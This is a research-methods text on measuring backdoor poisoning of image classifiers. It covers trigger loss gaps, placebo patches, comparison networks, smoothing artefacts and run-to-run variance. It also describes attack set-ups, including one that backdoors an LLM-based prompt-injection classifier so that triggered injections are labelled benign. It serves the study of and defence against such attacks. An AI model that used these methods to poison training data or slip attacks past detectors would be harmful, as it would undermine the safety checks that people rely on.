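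When both losses are low, removing the trigger only lowers the probability of the target label from 0.98 to 0.95. In a dirty-label attack, this points to memorisation, but in a clean-label attack the network may just recognise the bird. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation as the effect of training on an example on the model's ability to predict that example. One can estimate this effect by preparing a few extra bird pictures in the same way, keeping them out of training, and scoring them without the patch. If their loss is also about 0.05, the network recognises birds of this kind without needing to remember individual pictures.

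A large gap with a low attack success rate can also have two causes. The network may have memorised each picture together with its patch, so that neither is enough alone. Or it may have learned a weak link between the patch and the label, which determines the prediction only when the rest of the picture is hard to recognise, as Tsipras and colleagues suspected for their blurry pictures. Measuring the loss on held-back pictures with the patch on can help tell these apart. If that loss is low, the patch works on new pictures of this kind, and something other than memorisation makes it fail on clear pictures of horses.

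A network that has not learned the backdoor at one checkpoint may still learn it later. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) poisoned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a different random patch for each of 1,000 target classes. The network learned this backdoor only after about 70 epochs, once it had started to overfit the training data. The final attack success rate was 2.1% with 5,000 poisoned pictures and 100% with 8,000.

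### When the gap closes again

Suppose the losses with and without the trigger are 0.05 and 3.0 after five epochs, but 0.01 and 0.05 after a hundred. The gap has closed because the network no longer needs the trigger to predict the training label on these pictures. In a dirty-label attack, it has memorised the wrong label for the unpatched horse, perhaps because random crops sometimes removed the patch during training. In a clean-label attack, it may have learned to recognise the bird. The attack success rate could stay at 95% in both cases, because the network can learn to predict the label without the trigger and still respond to the trigger.

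The gap also closes if the loss with the trigger rises to 3.0. Then the network no longer gives the target label on the patched pictures, and the attack has probably weakened. A plot of the gap alone looks the same in both cases.

### Dirty-label and clean-label gaps

In a dirty-label attack, removing the trigger leaves an ordinary image of a horse, and the loss is still computed against the label "bird". A good classifier should have a high loss on this image whether or not anyone has poisoned the training data, so we learn little about the backdoor from the high loss. The low loss with the trigger is informative because it shows that adding the patch makes the network predict "bird" for a horse that it would otherwise classify correctly.

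The gap depends partly on how well the network recognises horses. If, without the patch, it gives "horse" a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes, the loss against "bird" is 6.1. If the probability of "horse" rises to 0.999, the loss is 9.1. The gap therefore grows by 3 if the loss on the patched picture stays the same.

In a clean-label attack, a high loss without the trigger means that the network fails on a correctly labeled picture, which is unusual for a training example. As with the altered cars of 2019, the picture may be hard to classify, the patch may have affected learning, or both. The right baseline is therefore a set of equally hard pictures of the same class that never had a patch.

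The same gap of 2.98 can come from a network that classifies the unpatched picture correctly or from one that misclassifies it. Averaging gaps over the two kinds of attack mixes these cases.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The trigger gap alone is evidence only about whether the trigger is necessary, which is one of three things people may mean when they say that a network "relies on the trigger". The trigger is *necessary* if the network stops giving the target label to the poisoned training examples without it. It is *sufficient* if adding it to new inputs produces the target label. The response is *specific* if other patterns don't have the same effect.

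A small gap between the two losses can't rule out a working backdoor. Suppose the loss on the poisoned examples is 0.02 with the trigger and 0.05 without it, but the attack success rate is 95%. In a clean-label attack, this would mean that the network classifies the training birds correctly without the patch and also usually classifies a patched horse as a bird. The patch is sufficient to produce the label "bird" on new pictures, even though it isn't necessary for that label on the training pictures.

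The attack success rate on held-out inputs tests whether the trigger is sufficient to produce the target label. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, used a more elaborate test that also works on the poisoned training examples. They put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, changed the labels to the target class, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. They then scored each poisoned picture only with networks that had not trained on it. The more of the other poisoned pictures these networks had trained on, the more strongly they favoured the target label, on average. Memory of the scored picture can't explain this. The output on clean pictures hardly changed.

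Testing whether the network responds specifically to the trigger requires other patterns. A *placebo patch* has the same size, position and contrast as the trigger, but a different arrangement of pixels that never appeared in training. If the placebo also produces the target label, the network responds to odd patches in that corner in general. Testing several placebos is best, because a random black-and-white pattern of nine pixels matches the trigger at 4.5 pixels on average.

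A *near-miss trigger* keeps most of the pattern but, for example, moves the patch by one pixel, reverses the colour of one pixel, or halves the contrast. If near misses work and placebos fail, the network responds to a family of similar patterns. The faint and full-strength patches that Tsipras and colleagues tested belong to such a family.

In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) quantify this kind of test with a "trigger generalization gap", the success rate of the trained trigger minus that of unseen variants. Both rates are measured on new inputs, and the gap has little to do with the trigger gap in the loss, despite the similar name. A small value means the response is not very specific to the trained trigger.

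In several experiments, patterns that look quite unlike the trigger have also worked. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) trained a network to distinguish pandas from airplanes, with a patch of random colours as the trigger for "airplane". Without using the trigger, they searched for changes to panda pictures that misled a smoothed version of the network, then made new patches from the most conspicuous areas of colour. One of these patches succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the original trigger. Patches cropped at random from the same altered pictures succeeded only 20.4% of the time.

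In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) suggest why this happens. They averaged a network's internal values over pictures with the trigger and over the same pictures without it, and took the difference as a "backdoor direction". Then they searched for small changes to a picture that moved the network's internal values in that direction and made the target label more probable. After defences had cut the original trigger's success rate to that of random guessing, these changes still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

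This is good evidence that the vulnerability remains after the network stops responding to one pattern, but a success rate above 90% alone doesn't show that each change uses the backdoor. The search fits the change to the picture, and such searches can fool unpoisoned networks too. An ordinary search that ignored the backdoor direction had comparable success, so the team also measured whether the changes it found pointed the same way inside the network.

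Results for text also vary. *BadEngram* (2026) reports almost no success when the trigger's tokens are reversed, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found other trigger words that worked.

### A network trained without poison

A patch may affect a network that has never trained on it, perhaps because the patch covers a useful detail or happens to resemble something in the target class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches that act like backdoors in networks trained on clean data, including publicly available networks. So the same inputs, with and without the trigger, should also go through a comparison network trained without poison.

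The comparison network should have the same design, training schedule and clean examples. In a dirty-label attack, it is also best to leave the unpatched originals out of its training data, because they would raise its loss without the trigger.

Subtracting the comparison network's gap from the poisoned network's gap gives a difference in differences:

$$D = \left(\ell^{\,P}_{\text{without}} - \ell^{\,P}_{\text{with}}\right) - \left(\ell^{\,C}_{\text{without}} - \ell^{\,C}_{\text{with}}\right),$$

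where $P$ marks the poisoned network and $C$ the comparison network. Suppose the poisoned network has losses of 3.00 and 0.02, and the comparison network has losses of 3.20 and 2.80. The gaps are 2.98 and 0.40, so $D$ is 2.58. In terms of probabilities, the patch makes "bird" about 20 times more probable in the poisoned network and 1.5 times more probable in the comparison network. The effect that remains for the poisoning to explain is the ratio of the two, a factor of about 13.

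The method comes from econometrics, where it compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Lesci and colleagues used it to measure memorisation in language models. They measured how a model's performance on a batch of text changed between just before it trained on that batch and a later checkpoint, then subtracted the change on held-out text over the same period. This is valid only if performance on both texts would have followed the same trend without training on the batch.

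The corresponding assumption for backdoors is that, without the poisoned examples, the patch would have affected the poisoned network as much as it affects the comparison network. One comparison network gives only weak support for this assumption, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can respond differently to the patch. Training several comparison networks shows how much the patch's effect varies by chance.

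A placebo patch allows a similar subtraction within one network. The trigger's gap is $\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{trigger}}$ and the placebo's is $\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{placebo}}$. When one is subtracted from the other, the loss on the unpatched picture cancels:

$$\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{trigger}}\right) - \left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{placebo}}\right) = \ell_{\text{placebo}} - \ell_{\text{trigger}}.$$

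Comparing the loss on a picture with the trigger to the loss on the same picture with a different patch is enough to remove the effect of having any patch in the corner, but it can't show whether the trigger already had a special effect before the poisoning.

The difference in differences can also be calculated from success rates instead of losses, and a user study by Sun and colleagues provides the four rates needed. Five participants who were new to backdoor attacks used the team's method to build patches for poisoned and clean networks. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% on clean ones, while random patches succeeded 8% and 3% of the time. The difference in differences is (97 − 8) − (6 − 3), or 86 percentage points. Poisoning thus accounts for nearly all of the patches' success, but the participants built a separate patch for each network, so the result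 describes the method rather than a single trigger.

### How the gap can grow without a change in behaviour

Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. With two classes, the loss and the prediction depend only on the *margin*, which is the logit of the target label minus the logit of the other label. If the margin is $m$, the loss against the target label is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. The network predicts the target label when $m$ is positive and the other label when it is negative.

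Now take a poisoned example with a margin of 3 with the trigger and −3 without it, and double every logit.

| | Margin with trigger | Margin without trigger | Loss with trigger | Loss without trigger | Trigger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | −3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 3 |
| After | 6 | −6 | 0.002 | 6.002 | 6 |

The gap has doubled, but the network still predicts the same label for every input. It has only become more confident in those predictions. For the unpatched picture, greater confidence in the other label raises the loss measured against the target label.

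Ordinary training tends to increase the scale of the logits. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. No finite parameters make the loss zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering it by making the parameters larger. Meanwhile, their direction, which alone determines the predictions, gradually settles.

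In their theory, the size of the parameters grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so continuing from 10,000 to 100,000 steps would increase it by about a quarter. The loss on an input on the wrong side of the boundary would grow by roughly the same proportion. An input with its trigger removed is often on the wrong side for the target label, and because the network never trains on that version, nothing in training directly keeps its loss low.

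Deep networks don't follow the linear theory exactly, but rescaling affects their loss in the same way. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a formula for a small network that classifies four points correctly. Multiplying its output by ten lowers the loss from 0.40 to less than 0.001 without changing any prediction. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) report in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that after memorisation the growth in scale stops where weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, balances a small constant in the training algorithm Adam.

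If the network gives identical logits with and without the trigger, the gap is zero at any logit scale. Otherwise, the size of the gap can depend on the scale, which confounds comparisons between an early and a late checkpoint, or between a poisoned network and a more confident comparison network. Taking a difference in differences doesn't remove this problem, because each gap depends on its own network's scale.

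It helps to report accuracy beside the loss, as the share of poisoned examples that receive the target label at each checkpoint, with and without the trigger. In the two-class example, these shares are 100% and 0% both before and after the doubling, so the gap grows even though the trigger's effect on the predicted labels doesn't change. It also helps to check the typical margin on clean pictures. If it doubles over the same period as the gap, a change of scale is the likely explanation.

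Accuracy can't replace the loss, however. If removing the patch lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.99 to 0.60, the prediction stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51.

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. Classical statistical methods for finding bad data points rely on knowing how good data are distributed, for instance roughly in a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so an unusual pattern that appears with one label might be an attacker's work or just a rare natural feature.

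To support this, the team pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. Hats on cats are odd but plausible, and a method that flagged them would presumably flag many clean pictures too. In another example, the training data is unmodified, but adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a normally trained network classify it as "tennis ball", which is an ImageNet class. Earlier work also found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes a network more likely to classify them as "deer".

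From this, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something. Some defences assume that poisoned examples can be told apart from clean ones by the network's internal values, and others that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is *stronger* than any other equally common feature in the training set, where a feature's strength is how much one more example with it changes the network's output on other examples with it. In seven of eight test attacks, a score based on this assumption ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, it did so 61% of the time at first, and 99% after the team trained on smaller subsets with fewer poisoned pictures.

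The examples are convincing within their scope, but they are not a proof. They show that some triggers coincide with natural features, which is enough to defeat a detector meant to work on every attack. A particular trigger, such as an identical nine-pixel pattern in the corner of 300 photographs, may still be easy to find. An investigator could reasonably assume that photographs don't naturally share such a pattern, though this too is an assumption about the data.

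*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves a result about undetectability for a different threat, in which the attacker controls the training itself and plants a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use.

Researchers who know the trigger can still measure a trigger gap under Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. The researcher who added the patch can remove it and observe whether the prediction changes. The measurement is the same whether the patch counts as a backdoor or a feature.

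For the same reason, a large gap is not evidence of an attack. Painting the ball out of a picture labelled "tennis ball" would probably raise the loss a great deal even in a network trained without poisoned examples. Such a network is a useful comparison because it would show a similar gap for the tennis ball but little or none for a patch that owes its effect to poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise assume that a network trained without poisoned examples does poorly at giving patched pictures the target label.

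Someone who receives a trained network from a stranger doesn't have the trigger and usually doesn't have the clean data needed to train a second network for comparison. They can search for a patch that changes the network's answers when added to an input, but such patches exist for clean networks too, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the training data.

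## Noise, smoothing and sample size

Poor smoothing or sampling can make two loss curves move apart on a plot even when the network has not changed. This happens easily with only a few hundred poisoned examples.

### Batches with no poisoned pictures

Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 300 of 50,000 pictures and trained on batches of 50. The probability that such a batch contains no poisoned picture is about

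$$(1-0.006)^{50} \approx 0.74.$$

In an epoch of 1,000 batches, about 740 contain no poisoned pictures, 223 contain one and 37 contain more. A curve of the batch losses therefore consists mostly of gaps, and most of its points show the loss on a single picture. Plotting software may hide the gaps by drawing a line across them. Counting empty batches as zero is worse, because a true loss of 3.0 then averages to about 0.78. With 75 poisoned pictures, 93% of the batches are empty.

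Scoring all 300 pictures at every checkpoint avoids the problem. The curve can still wobble, because the direction of each training step depends partly on which pictures are in the batch.

### What smoothing does to a sudden drop

The usual remedy for a ragged curve is an exponential moving average. Each smoothed value $s_t$ mixes the newest loss $x_t$ with the previous smoothed value:

$$s_t = \beta s_{t-1} + (1-\beta)x_t.$$

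The factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger factor gives a smoother curve. If the noise is independent across values, a factor of 0.99 reduces its standard deviation to about 7% of what it was.

Smoothing also delays changes in the curve. Suppose the loss drops in a single step and then stays level. After $n$ values at the new level, a curve with smoothing factor $\beta$ has covered a share $1-\beta^n$ of the drop. With $\beta = 0.99$, it takes 69 values to show half of the drop and about 300 to show 95%. The sudden drop therefore looks gradual, and dating it by the halfway point places it 69 values too late. With $\beta = 0.9$, the same shares take only 7 and 29 values, but 23% of the noise remains.

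These are counts of recorded values, which may be many training steps apart. The code released with the 2019 experiment logs a loss every 100 steps, so 69 values span 6,900 steps, or nearly seven epochs. The lag would be even worse with the schedule of 126 checkpoints suggested earlier. If the loss dropped right after the first checkpoint, a curve smoothed with a factor of 0.99 would show only 72% of the drop by the end of training. The losses at those checkpoints hardly need smoothing, since each is an average over 300 pictures.

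A logarithmic axis exaggerates the delay caused by smoothing. When the loss drops from 3.00 to 0.01, the smoothed curve is still at 0.16 after 300 values, sixteen times the true loss. A centred moving average instead makes the backdoor seem to form too early, because a curve that averages 50 values on each side starts to fall 50 values before the loss does.

Smoothing only one of two curves can create a gap between them. Suppose the losses with and without the trigger both drop from 2.30 to 0.01 at the same step, and only the loss without the trigger is smoothed, with a factor of 0.99. After 69 values at the lower level, the plot shows a gap of 1.14 when the true gap is zero, as if the trigger made the target label about three times as probable.

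It is best to plot the raw values faintly beneath the smoothed line, smooth every series the same way, and state the smoothing factor or window and the spacing of the values. The training step at which a change occurs should be read from the raw values.

### Mean and median

Suppose 285 of the 300 poisoned pictures have a loss of 0.01 and the other 15 have a loss of 5. The mean loss is

$$\frac{285 \times 0.01 + 15 \times 5}{300} = 0.26,$$

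and the median is 0.01. A loss of 0.26 corresponds to a probability of 0.77 for the target label, but none of the pictures has a probability anywhere near that. It is 0.99 for most of them and below 0.01 for the rest. These 15 might be pictures with such a bright corner that a faint patch barely shows.

The median does not reflect the 15 failures. If 149 pictures had a loss of 5, the median would still be 0.01, but the mean would be 2.49. Plotting both is better than choosing one. All curves in a plot should use the same statistic, unlike those in the 2019 figure.

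### Many small jumps

Suppose the loss on each of 300 pictures drops from 3.00 to 0.01 in a single step, but at different times, spread evenly between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The mean falls in a nearly straight line over those 2,000 steps, so a gradual fall in the mean is no evidence that the loss on single examples falls gradually. The median stays at 3.00 until about step 2,000, then drops to 0.01 within a few steps, which would wrongly suggest that all the examples change together.

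A histogram of the losses when their mean has fallen halfway, to 1.5, can show whether the pictures switch one by one or all improve together. If they switch one by one, the histogram has a peak near 3.00, another near 0.01, and almost nothing near 1.5. If they improve together, most of the losses are near 1.5.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, names group averaging as one reason people came to see such learning as slow and gradual. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologist Estes warned early on that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same mean curve. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* fitted a separate curve to each of 20 rodents. Ten first improved in the first session and ten in the second, but most transitions took only about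 10 to 20 trials. An average over all 20 animals would have spread the improvement over both sessions.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a smooth average loss also hides many abrupt drops in language models. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. The groups matched the positions of the digits. The skill of carrying a digit showed up in the groups only when they also split each example's loss into parts, one for each of several directions in which the parameters moved.

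Even a single example's loss curve can reflect several changes in the network. The loss on a patched horse labelled "bird" may fall because the network has learned the patch, and later fall further because it has memorised the picture.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a drop by subtracting the change in loss over the previous few checkpoints from the change over the next few. For a loss that falls and levels off, the difference is most negative at the top of the drop and most positive at the bottom. The two dates can be far apart, so it matters which one a paper reports.

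### Twenty examples or three hundred

The standard error measures how far the mean of a random sample typically lies from the population mean. For $n$ examples whose losses have standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$. In the example with 15 badly classified pictures, the standard deviation is 1.09, so the standard error is 0.063 for 300 pictures and 0.24 for 20. With 20 pictures, the standard error is almost as large as the mean loss of 0.26.

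The calculation can also fail completely with 20 pictures. If 5% of pictures are hard for the network, 36% of random samples of 20 contain no hard ones. Such a sample has a mean loss of 0.01 and an estimated standard error of zero, so the estimate looks precise even though it misses nearly all of the true average loss.

Real attacks can be this small. Tsipras and colleagues tried attacks with 20 pictures, and Alex and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 used between 25 and 1,500. If the individual losses vary equally in both cases, the average loss curve for 25 pictures is nearly eight times as noisy as the curve for 1,500.

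When the scoring set contains every poisoned picture in the run, the mean for those pictures is exact. The standard error then matters only for broader claims, such as those about other pictures the attacker could have poisoned in the same way.

### Bands around a curve

An interquartile range shows how much the losses vary across examples, while a confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is and shrinks as the sample grows. With 300 losses sorted from lowest to highest, the interquartile range runs from about the 75th to the 225th, and a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 133rd to the 168th. With 20 losses, the interquartile range runs from about the 5th to the 16th and the confidence interval from the 6th to the 15th, so the two nearly coincide. A reader who mistakes the interquartile range for a confidence interval therefore greatly overestimates the uncertainty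 in the median with 300 examples, but only slightly with 20.

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the trigger gap without assuming that the losses follow a bell curve. It draws 300 pictures at random from the original 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the mean or median gap for this new set and repeats the procedure 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

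Resampling must keep each picture's two losses together, because a hard picture tends to have a high loss both with and without the trigger. If both losses have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the mean gap over 300 pictures is 0.037, but drawing the two sets of losses separately would give 0.082. Pairing matters less when the loss with the trigger is near zero for every picture, because that loss then varies little from picture to picture.

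Resampling each picture's whole loss trajectory also gives an interval for the date of a drop, because the date can be computed for each new set. But the bootstrap can't make up for kinds of pictures missing from the sample. If the 20 pictures include no hard ones, the 1,000 new sets won't either.

### One run is one run

A bootstrap over pictures estimates how the result might change with other pictures in the same network, but not how it might change if the network were trained again. All 300 losses come from the same parameters, and the poisoned pictures all teach the network to respond to the same patch, so the backdoor tends to succeed or fail on them together.

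Suppose the true mean loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the losses within a run have the standard deviation of 1.09 from before. With 300 pictures from one run, the standard error for the mean loss over all possible runs is 0.31. Using 3,000 pictures from that run lowers it only to 0.30, while using 100 pictures from each of three runs lowers it to 0.18.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how much runs can differ. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to classify prompts as harmless or as "injections", which try to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The training set contained 546 clean examples and between 15 and 24 injections with a trigger phrase added in front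 and the label "BENIGN". Lelle trained with each number of injections using three random seeds, which are numbers that fix a run's random choices. After training, Lelle measured the attack success rate on 60 test injections.

| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
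| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The runs differ most around the number of poisoned examples at which the attack starts to work reliably. With 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation was 21.7 points, so the best and worst of the three runs were roughly 50 points apart. With 23 examples, they differed by three test prompts out of 60.

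Lelle describes a standard deviation of 14 to 22 points for the whole range from 18 to 22 examples, but at 19 it was only 5.5. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, so neither the dip at 19 nor the exact position of the peak means much. The standard deviations also appear to have been calculated by dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as is usual for a sample, would raise each value by 22% and the peak to 26.6 points.

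The means are also uncertain. The success rate fell by 10 points between 21 and 22 examples, but the standard error of that difference is about 19 points, so the drop gives no reason to think the extra example weakened the attack.

Lelle first trained one adapter for each of a few widely spaced numbers of poisoned examples. The success rate was 1.7% with 10 examples and 100% with 25, which looks like a sudden switch. As Lelle points out, single runs can't distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth one with high variation between runs. The later runs suggest a gradual transition. If every run had either failed or succeeded completely, the standard deviation at 22 examples would have been about 47 points. Many adapters evidently learned a backdoor that worked only some of the time.

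The seed determined which examples were poisoned, the adapter's starting parameters and the order of the training data, and any of these could have caused the variation. Lelle attributes it to the choice of poisoned examples, since some sets of 22 injections might teach the trigger better than others. Keeping those examples fixed while changing the other two factors would help to test this explanation.

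A larger model with 7 billion parameters showed similar variation between runs, but with fewer poisoned examples. With five, the three runs had success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%. With 15, the mean was 96% and the standard deviation 4.4 points. The number of examples needed for consistent results therefore depends on the model.

These experiments measured success rates at the end of training, and Lelle didn't publish losses with and without the trigger. The results are still a good reason to distrust a single pair of loss curves from an attack that barely works, because another seed could give a very different gap between the curves.

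### Learning-rate drops and loss spikes

A drop in the learning rate, like those after 40,000 and 60,000 steps in the 2019 run, often lowers the losses on clean and poisoned examples together, because it can let the parameters settle into a low point that they had been jumping around. To check whether a bend at 40,000 steps is related to the backdoor, one can repeat the run with the first drop at 50,000. If the bend moves too, the learning rate schedule is causing it.

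Smoothing should restart at each drop in the learning rate. With the loss logged every 100 steps, there are 200 values between the two drops. A smoothing factor of 0.99 would show only 87% of the first fall in loss by the time the second began, and the two falls would look like one long decline.

A loss spike is a sudden rise in loss that usually fades as training continues. Alex and colleagues suggest that several simultaneous attacks make the losses less stable because the network has more ways to classify the pictures. Their detector, BaDLoss, compares whole loss trajectories, so one bad epoch could make many examples look unusual. It therefore skips any epoch whose loss is more than twice the average of the last three it kept.

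Suppose those three epochs had losses of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. Their average is 0.18, so the limit is 0.36, and BaDLoss skips an epoch with a loss of 0.50. Skipped epochs don't enter the average, so a long spike can't raise the limit. But if the loss settles at 0.40, BaDLoss skips every epoch from then on.

The rule can also miss a spike, because it uses the average loss over the whole epoch, while BaDLoss measures the loss on each example at the end. On CIFAR-10, an epoch in these experiments had about 390 batches. If the loss rose from 0.15 to 3 for the last ten batches, the epoch's average would be only 0.22. BaDLoss would keep the epoch, even though it measured every example's loss during the spike.

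A spike that affects only the 300 poisoned pictures is even harder to catch this way, because it barely changes the average over all 50,000. For a plot of paired losses, it is better to look for spikes in the checkpoint scores, averaged separately for clean and poisoned examples.

### What to state beside the curves

A report of paired loss curves should state:

- how many poisoned, clean and held-out inputs each point covers, and whether they stayed the same throughout
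- how the researchers removed the trigger, and whether they scored in evaluation mode without augmentation
- the number of steps between checkpoints, and when the learning rate changed
- the smoothing method and its factor or window, with the raw values visible
- whether each curve is a mean or a median, and what the band around it represents
- how many runs there were and what the seed controlled, with a separate curve for each run if possible
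- which checkpoints the researchers left out, and by what rule

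## Whether poisoned examples are learned faster than clean ones

Networks learn poisoned examples before clean ones under some attacks but not others. Much of the work on defences nevertheless starts from the claim that they always do. The evidence for this claim is the loss on poisoned examples with the trigger in place, whereas Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the loss with and without the trigger.

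### Nine attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%

The claim that poisoned examples are learned faster than clean ones comes mainly from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. The paper poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with one attack at a time, trained a small residual network on the result without augmentation, and plotted the average loss on the clean and the poisoned examples. For all nine attacks, the poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss during the first few epochs, and for six of them it was close to zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the other three, which were SIG, which adds faint stripes to correctly labelled pictures, and two attacks that work on the network's internal values, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack.

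The team explains this by arguing that an attack needs an easily learned trigger, because otherwise it would fail or need far more poisoned examples. They conclude that the stronger an attack is, the faster its loss drops. Their success rates fit this order. The six fast attacks succeeded at least 99.76% of the time, SIG 99.46%, the latent backdoor 99.13% and feature collision 88.52%. But eight of the nine are within one percentage point of one another, so the link between strength and speed depends heavily on feature collision.

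A poisoning rate of 10% is also very high. It means 5,000 poisoned pictures, so the network has seen the trigger 10,000 times after two epochs. With the 300 poisoned cars of the 2019 experiment, that would take 33 epochs. When the team varied the rate for the patch attack from *BadNets*, the poisoned loss likewise fell faster at 5% than at 1%, and faster still at 10%.

For the two clean-label attacks among the nine, 5,000 pictures is the whole target class. If the team calculated the poisoning rate in the same way for these attacks, the network saw no unmarked pictures of that class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the success rates of the two attacks fell to 62% and 54%, while four dirty-label attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time. The curves at 10% are therefore a poor guide to clean-label attacks in which the attacker controls only a few hundred pictures.

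The clean baseline in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* is an average, like the one in the 2019 figure, so a minority of hard pictures can keep it high. The curves show that the network learned the poisoned examples faster than clean ones on average, but they don't show whether it learned them faster than the easiest clean pictures.

### Slower attacks

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with three attacks: the small patch, SIG, and a pattern blended into the whole picture. They varied the poisoning rate for all three, and the trigger strength for SIG and the blended pattern. In most cases the poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss, and it fell fastest when the poisoning rate was high and the trigger was strong.

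The small patch was the exception. The loss on its poisoned examples fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the attack reached a high success rate by the end of training. This doesn't fit the rule that stronger attacks are learned faster. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cites an earlier paper in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, and notes that the earlier paper covered only simple patch attacks.

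Wu and colleagues suspect that augmentation damages the patch. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* supports this, since it switched augmentation off and the loss on examples with a patch fell quickly. But the two experiments also used different networks, so the comparison isn't controlled. Training the same network with and without augmentation would settle the question and would take little compute.

Augmentation is unlikely to explain every slow attack. Alex and colleagues plotted the average loss for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one at a time, over 50 epochs. Every curve differed from the clean one, some falling faster and some more slowly. The team switched augmentation off during the part of training where their method tracks losses. If these curves come from the same set-up, something else must have slowed the slower attacks. One likely cause is the smaller number of poisoned pictures, which ranged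 from 25 to 1,500.

In one attack, pictures blended with random noise were much harder for the network to learn than clean pictures when the poisoning rate was low, but easier when it was high enough. Both cases used the same kind of trigger, so how quickly a trigger is learned depends on the poisoning rate too. At some rate in between, the average loss curve for poisoned examples should therefore lie close to the curve for clean ones.

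Earlier researchers had started from opposite assumptions, as Alex and colleagues point out, and both groups were right about the attacks they had studied. Some assumed that poisoned examples were the easiest in the training set, because the trigger is a strong clue, while others assumed they were unusually hard, because the trigger conflicts with the rest of the image.

### More than one target label

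The attacks described so far give every picture with the trigger the same label. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which the same trigger leads to different labels, depending on what the picture shows. With ten target labels, pictures from each class get the label of the next class in the list, as in the attack on handwritten digits by Gu and colleagues. With fewer targets, the attacker divides the ten classes into groups and gives each group its own label.

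The researchers put a white 3-by-3-pixel square on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained an 18-layer residual network with one, two, five, eight or ten target labels. The loss on poisoned examples dropped rapidly in the early epochs only with one target. This early advantage faded as the number of targets grew, and with ten the loss on poisoned examples was higher than the loss on clean ones.

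Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the network has learned to detect the white square but can't yet recognise anything else in the picture. With a single target label, detecting the square is enough to bring the loss close to zero. With $X$ equally common targets, the best the network can do is to give each of them a probability of $1/X$, so its loss can't be lower than

$$-\ln\frac{1}{X} = \ln X.$$

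That loss is 0.69 for two targets, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. With ten targets, it is no better than the loss of a network that ignores the square and spreads its probability evenly. To reduce the loss further, the network has to recognise the horse, detect the square, and give the label that follows "horse". This is more than a clean picture requires, and the network has far fewer poisoned examples to learn from.

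Having to learn more targets also makes the attack less successful when poisoned examples are scarce. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the success rate was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

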